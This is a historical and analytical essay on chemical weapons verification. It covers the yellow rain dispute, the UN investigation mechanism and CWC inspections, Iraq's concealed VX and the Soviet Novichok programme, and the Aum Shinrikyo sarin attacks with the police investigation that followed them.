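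The Security Council adopted Resolution 620 six days after the ceasefire, promising to consider "appropriate and effective measures" if anyone used chemical weapons again. Iraq had begun an offensive against the Kurds in the north the day before. Two US Senate staff members, Galbraith and Van Hollen, interviewed refugees and found "overwhelming evidence" that Iraq had used chemical weapons on Kurdish civilians during the offensive. The refugees estimated that gas and other military operations had together caused thousands of civilian casualties. The Council imposed no measures on Iraq in response.

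### Yellow rain

The investigators in Iran had fresh evidence and a government that wanted them there. The inquiry into the American accusation about mycotoxins, made three years earlier, lacked both advantages.

From the later 1970s, Hmong refugees from Laos described aircraft dropping a coloured substance, often yellow, on their villages, after which people bled, vomited and died. Similar reports came from Cambodia and Afghanistan. In September 1981 the US Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, announced in West Berlin that the United States had physical evidence for its charge against the Soviet Union and its allies. The evidence was a leaf and stem from Cambodia in which Chester Mirocha, a plant pathologist at the University of Minnesota, had found high levels of three trichothecenes, poisons that certain moulds produce. He later reported the toxins in other samples and in the blood and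 urine of people who said they had survived attacks.

US Army chemists and British government scientists tested dozens of samples but could not confirm the result. They did find a large amount of pollen in the yellow spots.

The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues, among them the bee specialist Thomas Seeley and the pollen specialist Joan Nowicke, proposed that the spots were bee droppings. The spots matched bee droppings in size and colour, and the pollen grains were hollow, as they are after a bee has digested the protein inside. Asian honeybees leave their nests in swarms to defecate, often too high for people on the ground to notice. In 1984 Meselson and Seeley went to Thailand and were caught in a shower of bee droppings. The group published its case in *Scientific American* the following year.

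Some American officials suggested in reply that the attackers had deliberately mixed pollen into the poison. Officials also argued that bee droppings could not explain toxins in blood or the deaths that refugees described. The pollen suggestion was strained, because someone would have had to collect pollen that bees had already digested. The blood argument was stronger, but it depended on a few positive tests that other laboratories had not reproduced, and moulds can also produce these toxins in food. Meselson and his colleagues also criticised the refugee interviews, because interviewers had often sought out people who claimed to have seen an attack and had mixed hearsay with eyewitness accounts. A US government team that re-examined the accounts in Thailand in the mid-1980s could not substantiate them.

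The bee explanation accounts well for the yellow spots, but it does not prove that nobody used chemical weapons in Laos. A few researchers still defend the original charge, and the US government has never withdrawn it. The Hmong were certainly under attack by other means. A UN expert group interviewed refugees in Thailand and Pakistan but could not enter Laos, Cambodia or Afghanistan, and in 1982 it reported that it could neither prove nor disprove the allegations. Many samples had passed from hand to hand for weeks or months before a chemist saw them, and nobody had an unexploded bomb to examine.

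Use is therefore the most visible stage only when investigators can reach the site. When they cannot, a real attack may go unproven, and a natural event may be mistaken for an attack.

### A standing power to investigate

In December 1982, the General Assembly asked the Secretary-General, Javier Pérez de Cuéllar, to investigate alleged breaches of the Geneva Protocol. The yellow rain allegations were still unresolved, and the Soviet bloc voted against the request. The request remained contentious, and when he investigated in 1984, he relied on the moral duties of his office instead.

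On 30 November 1987, the General Assembly strengthened the Secretary-General's power to investigate alleged chemical attacks. According to the United Nations' *Relating to the Secretary General's Mechanism for Investigation of Alleged Use*, Resolution 42/37 C asked him to investigate reports from any member state, develop technical procedures with the help of experts, and keep lists of specialists offered by governments. In Resolution 620, the Security Council encouraged him to investigate promptly. *Secretary-General's Mechanism for Investigation of Alleged Use of Chemical and Biological Weapons*, by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), uses the arrangement's present name and describes its purpose as establishing the facts objectively and scientifically.

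The Secretary-General could now start an inquiry without a vote in the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members could have blocked it. The lists of experts also saved time, which mattered because samples could evaporate, as they had in 1987. But his team still needed the consent of the country it wanted to enter, so the new mechanism would not have got anyone into Laos. It also carried no penalties. According to UNODA's *Past UNSGM Investigations of the Secretary-General's Mechanism*, the UN used it in Mozambique and Azerbaijan in 1992, and then not again for chemical weapons until Syria in 2013.

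The mechanism covered only the use of chemical weapons. Nobody yet had the right to inspect the plants where Iraq had made its gas, or to ask what else it was making there, which included VX.

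## 1989 to 1998: the ban on production and the state programmes that stayed hidden

Iraq's gas attacks helped to revive interest in a treaty banning chemical weapons. In January 1989, 149 states met in Paris and condemned the use of such weapons. UN inspectors gained the right to enter Iraq's chemical plants in 1991, after Iraq lost the Gulf War. In 1992, negotiators in Geneva finished the text of the CWC, which they had been discussing for more than a decade. Inspectors first gained a right of entry in most other countries when the CWC took effect in 1997, and it was narrower than the one they had in Iraq.

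A state that joins the CWC accepts the ban on all four stages and promises to destroy any chemical weapons it has. It may not use them even in retaliation, which had remained a legal reason to keep a stockpile under the Geneva Protocol.

### How the checks work

The general purpose criterion bans toxic chemicals according to their intended purpose, so it covers even those that nobody had invented in 1992. The permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons and law enforcement, though states later disputed the law enforcement exemption. A laboratory may keep a little sarin to test gas masks, for example, but not ten tonnes. The criterion defines what is illegal but does not help inspectors find it, so they have to infer a chemical's purpose from its type, quantity and surroundings.

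Negotiators therefore sorted the chemicals that most needed watching into three schedules. Schedule 1 contains agents with almost no civilian use, such as sarin, VX and mustard, and a state may hold no more than one tonne of them in total. Schedule 2 chemicals have some civilian uses, usually on a modest scale. Industry makes Schedule 3 chemicals, such as phosgene, in bulk. Inspectors use the schedules to decide where to look, but an unlisted chemical, such as chlorine, can still be a weapon.

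Within 30 days of joining, a state must declare its chemical weapons and any plant that has made them since 1946. It must also report each year on civilian plants that handle scheduled chemicals above certain amounts, and on large plants that make other organic chemicals. OPCW inspectors visit some of these plants, usually with two to five days' notice, to check that the declaration is accurate and that nobody is making Schedule 1 chemicals there. In the years before the Covid-19 pandemic, they carried out about 240 industry inspections a year, and members had declared roughly 5,000 plants that were open to inspection.

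Routine inspectors visit only sites that a state has declared. A member that suspects an undeclared site can ask the other state to explain. Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, it can also ask the Executive Council, the OPCW's governing body of 41 states, to clarify the matter. If it still has doubts after 60 days, it can request a special session of all the members. It can also demand a challenge inspection without taking these steps first.

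To request a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state names the site and the suspected breach. The accused state cannot refuse, and the Executive Council can stop the inspection only if 31 of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. The accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives in the country, and must bring it to the edge of the site within 36 hours of its arrival. The inspectors can then watch the exits while they negotiate access with the accused state. They must be let in within 108 hours of arriving, which may be five days after the first notice, and then have up to 84 hours to inspect the site.

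Under the rules on managed access, the host may protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. It may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and let inspectors enter only some of the rooms, which they choose. It may also restrict sample analysis to testing for scheduled chemicals or their breakdown products. If it withholds full access, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the inspectors in another way.

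| Check | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Gaps and contradictions, for example when two states report different amounts for the same trade | A programme that the state leaves out altogether |
| Routine industry inspection | Schedule 1 chemicals or unexplained equipment at a declared plant | Undeclared plants, and work that stopped before the visit |
| Challenge inspection | Weapons, residues or unsuitable equipment at any site that a member names | Sites that nobody suspects, and items that the host moves in time |
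| Challenge inspection under tight managed access | Scheduled chemicals in the places that inspectors reach | Agents that are not on the schedules |

As of October 2026, no member had publicly requested a challenge inspection. In the treaty's first five years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violations but did not request an inspection. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have requested one in April 2018 instead of launching air strikes on Syria.

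Governments have reasons not to request an inspection. If the inspectors find nothing, the accused state can claim to have been cleared. The accuser may have to expose an informant to direct the team to the right building, and the accused can demand an inspection in return. The possibility of an inspection might still deter some violators, but it must deter them less after 29 years without a request.

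### The stockpiles that states declared

The checks worked well on weapons that states admitted to having. The OPCW (2023) confirmed that the United States had destroyed its last declared chemical munition on 7 July 2023, at a plant in Kentucky, and that no declared stockpile remained anywhere. Eight states had declared a total of about 72,000 tonnes of agent, more than nine-tenths of it Russian or American. The American effort took over 30 years, according to the US broadcaster VOA. VOA also quotes the OPCW as saying that no international body had previously verified the destruction of an entire category of declared weapons of mass destruction.

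The United States finished destroying its chemical weapons 11 years after the treaty's final deadline of 2012. But other members knew about the delay throughout, because inspectors watched the destruction and counted the munitions.

This is a large achievement for a ban on possession, but inspectors could only count what states declared. The Irish news site The Journal noted in its report on the American announcement that some states are believed to have kept secret reserves, and Syria's declaration turned out to be incomplete. The two largest owners had also decided they no longer wanted most of their chemical weapons, so their compliance is weak evidence of how the treaty would restrain a state that did want them.

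### Can inspections be strong enough without being too strong?

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that more intrusive inspections often cannot solve the problem of hidden stockpiles. An inspection thorough enough to catch cheating may also reveal secrets that help an enemy, and a state will refuse an inspection that would reveal too many.

They build a model in which one state might secretly arm and another tries to detect it. Leaving aside the discount that they apply to future payoffs, the first state keeps to a deal when

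(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × reward ≥ λ × gain − cost

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort to arm succeeds within a given period, and τ is the chance that monitors detect the effort. The reward is what the state would lose if the deal collapsed. The gain is how much better off the state would be with new weapons than if it were caught and punished, and the cost is what it spends trying to get them.

Suppose λ is 0.3, the reward is 4, the cost is 0.5 and the gain is 8. The state will comply if monitors have at least a 0.25 chance of detecting a violation. If the gain rises to 10, the required chance rises to about 0.46. Monitoring has to be closer when a weapon is more useful or quicker to build. It is also harder when the weapon resembles civilian goods, as chemical weapons do.

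Each deal also has a ceiling on access, above which the monitoring state learns so much about the other's weaknesses that it would rather exploit them than keep the deal. If this ceiling is lower than the access needed to deter cheating, no deal is possible. In the 1930s, for example, British officials resisted inspections of their armed forces because these would have shown how low their stocks of war material had fallen.

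Coe and Vaynman assume that a state which succeeds in arming will reveal its new weapons to gain bargaining power, which is why λ appears on the left side of the formula. This assumption fits chemical weapons badly. Germany did not do this with tabun, and neither Iraq nor the Soviet Union did it with the nerve agents described below. If success also stays secret, monitors in the second example need a 0.63 chance of detection instead of 0.46. But a secret weapon gives its owner no bargaining power until someone learns of it, so the gain may also be smaller.

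The CWC's history supports the idea that states face this trade-off. In 1984 the United States proposed challenge inspections at short notice, with very few limits on where inspectors could go. The Soviet Union unexpectedly accepted mandatory inspections in 1987, and American agencies then began to worry about Soviet inspectors at their own secret sites. In 1991 the United States backed weaker rules. Coe and Vaynman describe a similar retreat in the talks on the 1987 treaty that banned land-based intermediate-range missiles. The two sides dropped "anytime, anywhere" inspections and agreed on narrower ones, with a sensor at a missile factory that could detect banned missiles without revealing the design of others.

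Managed access is the CWC's version of that sensor. Britain tested it at its own military sites in the late 1980s and concluded that a host could usually demonstrate compliance without revealing its secrets. The OPCW also fits one of the remedies that Coe and Vaynman suggest, a third-party monitor that reports only whether a state is complying. But a trial with a cooperative host is a weak test, and no state has requested a real challenge inspection, so there is no evidence of how managed access would work against a state with something to hide.

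The CWC now has 193 members, so its terms are clearly acceptable to most governments. Managed access may have solved the problem, or most governments may have had so little interest in chemical weapons that weak monitoring was enough. The American decision to join supports the second explanation, because the Senate approved the treaty in 1997 even though US intelligence analysts had little confidence that they could detect cheating.

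The timing may also have helped. Negotiators completed the CWC within a year of the Soviet Union's collapse, and Vaynman's 2026 book argues, according to New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*, that political upheaval inside a country can make arms control possible. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) examines a further difficulty, which is that states want to limit a technology's military uses without losing its civilian ones. The CWC handles this by allowing the chemicals for civilian purposes and banning them for weapons, so inspectors have the harder task of judging what the chemicals are for.

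The Iraqi and Soviet programmes began when production was still legal. Iraq broke a Security Council order when it hid its VX after the Gulf War, but the Soviet Union broke no treaty by developing Novichok. Like the tabun case, these two are therefore better evidence of how well a state can hide production than of how often states break a ban on it.

### How Iraq's VX came to light

In April 1991 the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and its longer-range missiles. It set up the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to check Iraq's compliance on everything except the nuclear programme. UNSCOM's inspectors could enter any site without notice, remove documents, question scientists, install cameras and fly over the country.

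Iraq told UN inspectors that it had only done laboratory research on VX. It had in fact produced the agent, and in 1991 it secretly destroyed its VX and many of the records, according to *Examples of lessons learned* (2005), an account by UNMOVIC, the UN commission that later replaced UNSCOM. Inspectors gradually found gaps in Iraq's story. Trade records and information from foreign suppliers showed that Iraq had bought large quantities of the ingredients, and interviews with Iraqi scientists did not match its declarations.

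Even so, UNSCOM's chairman, the Swedish diplomat Rolf Ekéus, told the Security Council in June 1995 that most of the work on chemical weapons and missiles was done. Iraq was demanding an end to sanctions and threatened to stop cooperating if it saw no progress by 31 August.

On 7 August Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of Iraq's weapons programmes, left Baghdad for Jordan. UNSCOM's *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995) reports that within a week Iraq had withdrawn its deadline and invited Ekéus back, claiming that Kamel had hidden information from both the inspectors and his own government. On 20 August UNSCOM took possession of a large cache of documents, found on a chicken farm according to its *Chronology of Main Events*. The chemical team found evidence about VX in the documents and confronted Iraqi officials, who then admitted to a much larger programme.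 In 1996 Iraq declared that it had made 3.9 tonnes of VX.

Kamel himself revealed less about VX than one might expect. UNSCOM's *Note for the File* (1995) records his conversation with Ekéus in Amman, two days after UNSCOM had obtained the documents. Kamel said that Iraq had put VX into bombs in the last days of the war with Iran but had not used them. He did not remember production resuming before the Gulf War, but said there might have been a little. He laughed off the story that he had hidden the documents. His defection seems to have mattered mainly because Iraqi leaders expected him to talk and hurried to disclose things first.

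How much the inspectors would have found without Kamel is disputed, and UNSCOM's own reports differ in emphasis. UNSCOM's December *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995) claimed that the disclosures confirmed what the commission had long believed. Iraq had admitted to a biological weapons programme in July, before Kamel left, because inspectors could show that it had imported far more material for growing bacteria than it could explain. But UNSCOM's *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives of the Netherlands* (1999) said that the commission had been "very substantially misled" by Iraq for four years. The commission had generally reached its earlier positive findings by taking Iraq's declarations at face value. Inspectors probably had good grounds for suspicion before August 1995, but not the proof that would have forced an admission about VX.

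Chemical evidence came last. Inspectors found traces of VX on production equipment only in 1997, after they had learned which plant to sample. In 1998 an American laboratory found breakdown products of VX on fragments of missile warheads. Iraq, which denied ever having put VX into weapons, disputed the result, so UNSCOM sent further fragments to laboratories in the United States, France and Switzerland. IPS's *Experts See Evidence of Chemical Weapon* (1998) reported that the American and French laboratories had found traces of a nerve agent and the Swiss one had not. UNMOVIC later reported, more cautiously, that only one laboratory in this second round had found a possible trace of a nerve agent, and that it was not necessarily VX.

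The remaining gaps looked serious. Iraq had possessed enough ingredients for 200 tonnes of VX, and inspectors could not verify its claims about production in 1990, according to an UNSCOM account from about 1998 reproduced in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Iraq Chemical Weapons* (2008). In July 1998 an inspector found a document suggesting that Iraq had used about 6,000 fewer chemical bombs in the 1980s than it had declared. Iraqi officials took the document and refused to return it.

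### When hiding the past made disarmament impossible to prove

Kamel had also told Ekéus that he had ordered the destruction of all Iraq's chemical weapons. This turned out to be largely true. After the invasion of 2003, searchers found munitions from before 1991 but no active programme and no usable stockpile of VX. Inspectors had trusted Iraq too much before 1995, and many governments then became too suspicious. Because Iraq had destroyed weapons and records in secret, even a truthful declaration was no longer convincing. American analysts knew how well Iraq had hidden things before, so they treated the lack of evidence for a current programme as what they would expect if Iraq were hiding one.

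Iraq also kept obstructing inspectors at Saddam's palaces and at the offices of his security service. Many officials in Washington concluded that he must be hiding weapons there. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on work by the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, suggest instead that Saddam was afraid of being overthrown. The service that hid the weapons programmes also guarded him, and the United States was helping his opponents. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup.

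Captured recordings are strong evidence for the trade-off because they show Saddam and his officials discussing it in private. The trade-off does not explain everything, since Iraq was also hiding real programmes until at least 1995. Managed access might have made the palaces easier to inspect, but it could not have removed Saddam's fear that some inspectors were spies.

### Novichok

The Soviet Union began developing a new family of nerve agents in the early 1970s. Much of the work took place at a state research institute for organic chemistry in Moscow and its branch at Shikhany on the Volga. The chemist Vil Mirzayanov worked at the institute for about 26 years. In the later 1980s his job was to keep foreign spies from detecting its work, by measuring the traces that escaped in its air and waste water. He found dangerous amounts of poison outside the building, but his superiors did not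 want to hear about it.

Mikhail Gorbachev announced in 1987 that the Soviet Union had stopped producing chemical weapons. Four years later, senior figures in the secret programme received the Lenin Prize. In October 1991, Mirzayanov wrote in a Moscow newspaper that the development of new weapons was continuing. The article attracted little attention, but he lost his job over it. In September 1992 he published a second article, written with another chemist, Lev Fedorov, in *Moscow News*, and spoke to the *Baltimore Sun*. The authorities then arrested him for revealing state secrets.

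The arrest made Mirzayanov's account more believable, because accusing him of revealing a secret programme implied that the programme existed. Andrei Zheleznyakov, a colleague who had been poisoned in a laboratory accident in 1987, also told journalists about the work. Russia had already signed the CWC when Mirzayanov went on trial behind closed doors in January 1994. The authorities dropped the case two months later.

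Russia later declared about 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons but no Novichok, and it has denied that a Novichok programme existed. In 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed everything it had declared. The inspectors had done their job correctly, but they counted only declared weapons, so their count did not include Novichok.

Other governments did not press the matter. According to German press reports from 2018, German intelligence obtained a sample from a Russian scientist in the 1990s and shared what it learned with several allies, none of which made it public. They had some reason for silence, since adding the agents to the schedules would have meant publishing their structures, which others might have copied. Mirzayanov published structures in a 2008 memoir, but the OPCW's scientific advisers still said in 2013 that they had too little information to comment on the agents.

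In November 2019, about 28 years after Mirzayanov's first article, members agreed to add Novichoks to Schedule 1. The decision followed the 2018 poisonings in Salisbury, England, and took effect in June 2020. These were the first chemicals added to the schedules.

Novichok weapons had been illegal all along under the general purpose criterion, but the delay in adding them to the schedules still mattered because routine inspectors concentrate on scheduled chemicals. Before 2020, even a challenge inspection at the right building in Shikhany might have missed them if the host had limited sample analysis to scheduled chemicals. The rule allowing that limit protects unrelated secrets, but it could also have helped hide the weapons.

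### Why visits were not enough

Iraq's biological programme shows most clearly what inspectors can miss inside a plant. UNMOVIC describes a factory at Al Dawrah that a foreign company had built to make foot-and-mouth vaccine. UN inspectors visited it from 1991 to 1995 and saw that it could make biological weapons, but judged it legitimate. They took no samples. Iraq then admitted that it had made a biological agent there before the Gulf War. Inspectors did take samples at another site, Al Hakam, but they tested negative. Iraq had already cleaned the equipment there and prepared a cover story.

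These inspectors were mostly looking for work that had ended before they arrived, which is harder than catching a plant in operation. Monitoring worked better on current activity. UNMOVIC found that Iraq did not produce missiles beyond the permitted range while inspectors monitored its missile industry, although it had the skill to do so. Iraq resumed banned missile work after they left in December 1998. Regular inspections may therefore prevent more violations than they detect.

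To learn about past or undeclared work, outsiders depended on events that no treaty can arrange. The Allies learned the scale of German tabun production because they defeated Germany, and UNSCOM could search Iraq only because Iraq had lost a war. Russia had not been defeated, so nobody could search its laboratories, and outsiders depended on people like Mirzayanov. Chance also played a part, since Kamel defected after a family quarrel.

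If each of 1,000 workers on a secret programme independently had a one in a thousand chance of going public in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so that year would be 63 per cent. A programme with those odds could hardly stay secret for two decades, as Novichok did, so Soviet chemists must have been far less likely to speak in public, at least until censorship weakened in the late 1980s. With 50 workers, the yearly chance would be only about 5 per cent, and a small programme in a police state might never produce a public witness.

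Insiders can also be wrong or have motives of their own, so their claims need checking. At the meeting in Amman, a nuclear inspector showed Kamel a faxed document about Iraq's bomb programme, and both men agreed that it was a forgery. Kamel's statement that the chemical weapons were gone was harder to check because Iraq had destroyed weapons in secret. Inspectors are most useful once they know where to look, as when they sampled the VX plant that Iraq had declared. An informant can tell them where to look when the state does not. Yet the CWC does not require its members to protect people who report a secret programme, and Mirzayanov could have gone to prison for years.

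## 1993 to 1995: Aum Shinrikyo's sarin and the attack on Matsumoto

Germany, Iraq and the Soviet Union could keep strangers away from the places where they made nerve agents. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group, was much less able to. It built a sarin plant near Mount Fuji in 1993 and 1994, in a democracy at peace, close to neighbours who complained about the smell. Treaties bind states, so stopping the group was a job for the Japanese police. They began to suspect Aum within about six weeks of its sarin attack on the city of Matsumoto in June 1994, but did not search the plant until March 1995, two days after Aum had attacked the Tokyo subway.

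### A plant with neighbours

Much of what outsiders know about the programme's inner workings comes from *オウム真理教* ("Aum Shinrikyo"), a study by Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012) for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They interviewed former members, several of them on death row. Prison visits lasted an hour at most, the team could not record them, and the head of Aum's germ weapons programme refused to talk. The interviews are good evidence of what members did and intended, but much weaker evidence of what the police knew.

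Shoko Asahara founded Aum as a yoga school in 1984. Tokyo's government at first refused to register it as a religion, because parents complained that Aum had taken their children. The government relented in August 1989, after Aum staged protests and threatened to sue the governor. Registration brought tax advantages and some legal protection from state interference. That November, Aum members murdered Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer acting for the families, together with his wife and baby son. They left an Aum badge in the flat, but the family was still officially missing in March 1995.

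Aum's chemist, Masami Tsuchiya, first made a little sarin in the summer of 1993. His superiors then wanted about 70 tonnes, which required a factory. The group set up two front companies to buy chemicals and eventually put about 100 members to work in a building it called Satyan No. 7. The UN later reported an estimated cost of $30 million.

Sources differ on how far the plant got. The Japanese Ministry of Justice's *Other Violent Incidents*, a summary of the 13 cases in which courts convicted Asahara, describes a nearly completed plant that Aum had begun to operate. *The Sarin Gas Attack in Japan and the Related Forensic Investigation* (OPCW, 2001) reports that the Japanese police laboratory found residues on the equipment and took them as proof that sarin had been produced at the site. Danzig and colleagues concluded in their second edition that the factory never produced sarin and that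 Aum's supply came from laboratories. The residues alone cannot easily settle this, since Aum had laboratories in the same compound. In any case, Aum's work left traces in the soil outside long before the factory was ready for mass production.

The authorities had come close to discovering Aum's weapons twice before without knowing it. In October 1990 police arrested three of its leaders over a fraudulent land purchase in the village of Namino. Aum feared a search and dismantled the chemical weapons work it had started there. Danzig and colleagues argue more generally that police pressure, though lax and intermittent, did much to hinder the programmes.

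The second occasion was in Tokyo, where residents complained at the end of June 1993 about a foul smell from Aum's eight-storey headquarters, according to *Bacillus anthracis Bioterrorism Incident, Kameido, Tokyo, 1993*. Health officials received 41 complaints on 30 June and 118 the next day, when neighbours also saw mist coming from the roof. Aum refused to let the officials in. The officials took air samples outside and found a nuisance but no obvious danger to health. Aum had been spraying anthrax bacteria, though of a harmless vaccine strain.

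Aum had used sarin before Matsumoto. It tried twice in late 1993 to kill Daisaku Ikeda, the leader of a rival religious group, and its own truck caught fire on the second attempt. In May 1994, according to Japan's Ministry of Justice, members put sarin on the car of a lawyer who was helping people leave the group, poisoning him. The police laboratory writes that investigators learned from questioning arrested suspects which poisons Aum had used in its smaller attacks. Prosecutors also limited the charges to speed up Asahara's trial, so the court record is incomplete.

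### Matsumoto

At about 10.40 p.m. on 27 June 1994, Aum members released sarin from a converted truck in a Matsumoto car park. The police heard about it 50 minutes later from an ambulance crew. Five people were already dead in their apartments, and two more died soon after reaching hospital. Dead fish floated in a nearby pond, and leaves withered on the trees.

An eighth victim died in 2008, which is why older accounts give seven deaths. Counts of the injured vary more widely. Trial records give about 140, and the police laboratory counted 274 people treated at hospitals. *The Tokyo subway sarin attack has long-term effects on survivors* gives about 660.

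The Nagano police laboratory's first tests found no poison. Three days later, the Nagano laboratory and a public health laboratory detected sarin in water from the pond, and the national police laboratory confirmed the result. The national laboratory had no sarin for comparison, so its chemists relied on published measurements. Detection was fairly quick for a poison that no Japanese police force had expected to encounter, and the police announced the finding about a week after the attack.

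The police wrongly suspected the pond's owner, Yoshiyuki Kono, who lived beside the car park and had made the first emergency call when his wife, Sumiko, collapsed. *Kōno Yoshiyuki*, a profile on the website Nippon.com, describes how officers found sarin in the pond and a number of chemicals in his house. The police leaked their suspicions, and newspapers and broadcasters presented him as the culprit, although prosecutors never charged him. Kono spent a month in hospital and received hate mail. His wife, the victim who died in 2008, never regained consciousness.

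Nobody could have made sarin from the chemicals in Kono's house. The sarin in his pond had drifted there, but the police seem to have taken it as a sign that the gas was made at his house. The profile suggests that an accident or a lone criminal was easier to believe in than an organised attack. Many newspapers later apologised to Kono.

Other evidence pointed to Aum, some of it early on. Olson (1999), in *Aum Shinrikyo*, notes that the gas drifted towards a small dormitory that housed three judges, all of whom were hearing a lawsuit against the group. Schreiber (2026), in *Could the Aum Supreme Truth’s deadly attack on the Tokyo subway*, explains that the former owner of land in Matsumoto wanted to cancel its sale because Aum had bought it through a dummy company. The court was due to rule in late June or early July, but it postponed the ruling indefinitely after the attack put one judge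 in hospital.

Within about a month, Nagano detectives had also traced purchases of chemicals that could be used to make sarin to an Aum front company. Kanagawa police, who were investigating the Sakamoto family's disappearance, found a mention of sarin in an Aum newsletter printed before the attack. This evidence didn't prove who had driven the truck, but it made the case against Aum far stronger than the one against Kono.

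### From the soil sample to the subway

Most of the dates below come from the account of Takashi Kakimi, who headed the criminal affairs bureau of the National Police Agency (NPA) at the time. He said little in public until he gave a series of interviews three decades later, which The Asahi Shimbun's *Ex-NPA official regrets allowing Aum cult to ‘go on the offensive’* (2025) reports. He also published a book, which Nippon.com reviews in *Why Couldn’t the Subway Gas Attacks Be Prevented?* Kakimi has a reputation to defend, but his book draws on the agency's records and he accepts some of the blame.

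| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Early August 1994 | The NPA learns of the chemical purchases and of the injured judge |
| 7 October | The NPA orders soil samples from around Aum's compound |
| 16 November | Its laboratory reports a breakdown product of sarin in the soil |
| 25 November | Kakimi's bureau drafts a plan to search Aum's sites with 600 investigators |
| 15 December | Police chiefs meet for an hour and decide that a search would be premature |
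| 1 January 1995 | The *Yomiuri Shimbun*, a national newspaper, reports the soil finding |
| 24 February | The bureau decides to search in early March with about 3,000 investigators |
| 28 February | Aum members abduct a notary official, Kiyoshi Kariya, in Tokyo |
| 17 March | The NPA and the Tokyo police in effect settle on 22 March |
| 20 March | Aum releases sarin on the Tokyo subway |
| 22 March | Police search Aum's sites |

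Reports of another smell led to the soil samples. Villagers near the compound had complained of it in July 1994, and in late September the Kanagawa police told the NPA about fumes that had killed plants there. According to Schreiber, a Nagano detective disguised himself as a hiker picking wild vegetables to collect the soil. Kakimi dates the sampling to October, while Danzig and colleagues place it after an accident at the plant in November. Kakimi's date is more likely to be right, since he had the police records.

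The newspaper report of 1 January alarmed Aum's leaders. They ordered members to destroy about 20 litres of stored sarin along with other poisons, and tried to disguise the plant by putting a Buddhist statue at its entrance. The clean-up lasted until the end of February. But one member had kept some of the materials, and in March the group hurriedly used them to make a new batch. It was about half as potent as the sarin used at Matsumoto, according to Danzig and colleagues.

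Aum probably had several ways of learning that a raid was coming. A weekly magazine reported on 16 March that a major raid was likely by early May, and Kakimi writes that six Aum followers were serving in the Tokyo police. The Japanese Ministry of Justice's *Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks* states that Asahara ordered the attack to prevent the raid. His followers chose five trains that all passed through Kasumigaseki, the station for the government ministries and police headquarters.

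This time chemists identified sarin two hours after the release, helped by what they had learned at Matsumoto. Official summaries give 13 deaths and more than 5,800 injured, the number of victims who received state benefits. Japan Today's *Survivors, relatives mark 31 years since sarin gas attack on Tokyo subway* (2026) gives 14 deaths and more than 6,000 injured. Danzig and colleagues think only a few hundred people suffered severe physical injuries.

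About 2,500 police took part in the raids two days later and found the plant and large stocks of chemicals. They arrested nearly all the perpetrators within two months. According to a 1995 US Senate staff report, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), conclusive evidence linking Aum to Matsumoto emerged only after these arrests, when several followers, including Tsuchiya, confessed. Japan executed Asahara in 2018.

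### Why the police waited

Making sarin was not a crime in Japan in November 1994, so the police could not charge Aum over the soil sample alone and needed another offence, such as murder or abduction. Kakimi's bureau built its plan around two people whom Aum had allegedly held captive, a former nurse in Yamanashi and an innkeeper in Miyazaki, but he says there was not enough evidence for arrests in either case. The CWC requires its members to pass laws against chemical weapons, and Japan's came into force only in 1995.

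The division of the police into prefectural forces also hindered the investigation. Only forces with a case against Aum in their own prefecture could investigate it, and in 1994 these were mainly Nagano, Yamanashi and Kanagawa. Each held part of the evidence. Nagano had the evidence about the chemical purchases and the judges, Kanagawa had the newsletter and the Sakamoto case, and the plant was in Yamanashi. The Tokyo police had the people and equipment for a large raid but no case of their own until Aum abducted Kariya on a Tokyo street. Kariya died in captivity the next day, and his abduction became the offence named on the search warrant.

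Many accounts also blame police caution towards a registered religion. The Los Angeles Times (2001) described Aum as hidden behind its religious status and its shell companies. Aum also filed more than 60 lawsuits in the 18 months after its registration. This caution may well explain why the police did so little about Aum between 1989 and 1993. It is harder to see in Kakimi's account of the following winter, which concerns evidence, manpower and the danger to officers entering a building that might contain sarin. As a retired police chief, Kakimi might prefer those reasons to admitting timidity, but they fit the dates. The police moved faster once the Tokyo force had a case, although Aum was still a registered religion.

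The police were also not looking for a chemical attack. *The lessons learned from the Tokyo subway sarin gas terrorist attack* argues that police leaders had never clearly told their intelligence department what to find out. Kakimi told The Japan Times (2025) that the police did not regard Aum as dangerous when he took up his post in September 1993.

A law against making sarin would probably have helped most in November, because the soil finding would then itself have been evidence of a crime. The law would not have supplied protective suits or brought in the Tokyo police. The chiefs who met on 15 December had enough information to suspect a sarin plant but chose to wait.

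### Did the attack expose the plant?

There is strong evidence that the Matsumoto attack helped expose Aum's sarin plant. Before the attack, complaints about smells achieved nothing, as the officials outside Aum's headquarters in Kameido had found. A year later, a similar complaint led to a soil test for sarin, because by then the police knew that someone in Japan had made it. The attack also gave detectives a reason to trace chemical purchases, and the victims included a judge whom Aum had a motive to harm. Without Matsumoto, the plant might have stayed hidden until Aum had finished it. Tsuchiya's colleague Tomomasa Nakagawa thought that mass production was only a few years away.

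Police had already tentatively chosen 22 March to search the plant when Aum attacked the subway, and Aum attacked because it expected the search. The subway attack, which killed more people than the one in Matsumoto, therefore came before the search but did not cause it. It did remove any remaining reason for delay, and the arrests that followed produced the confessions that settled who was responsible for Matsumoto.

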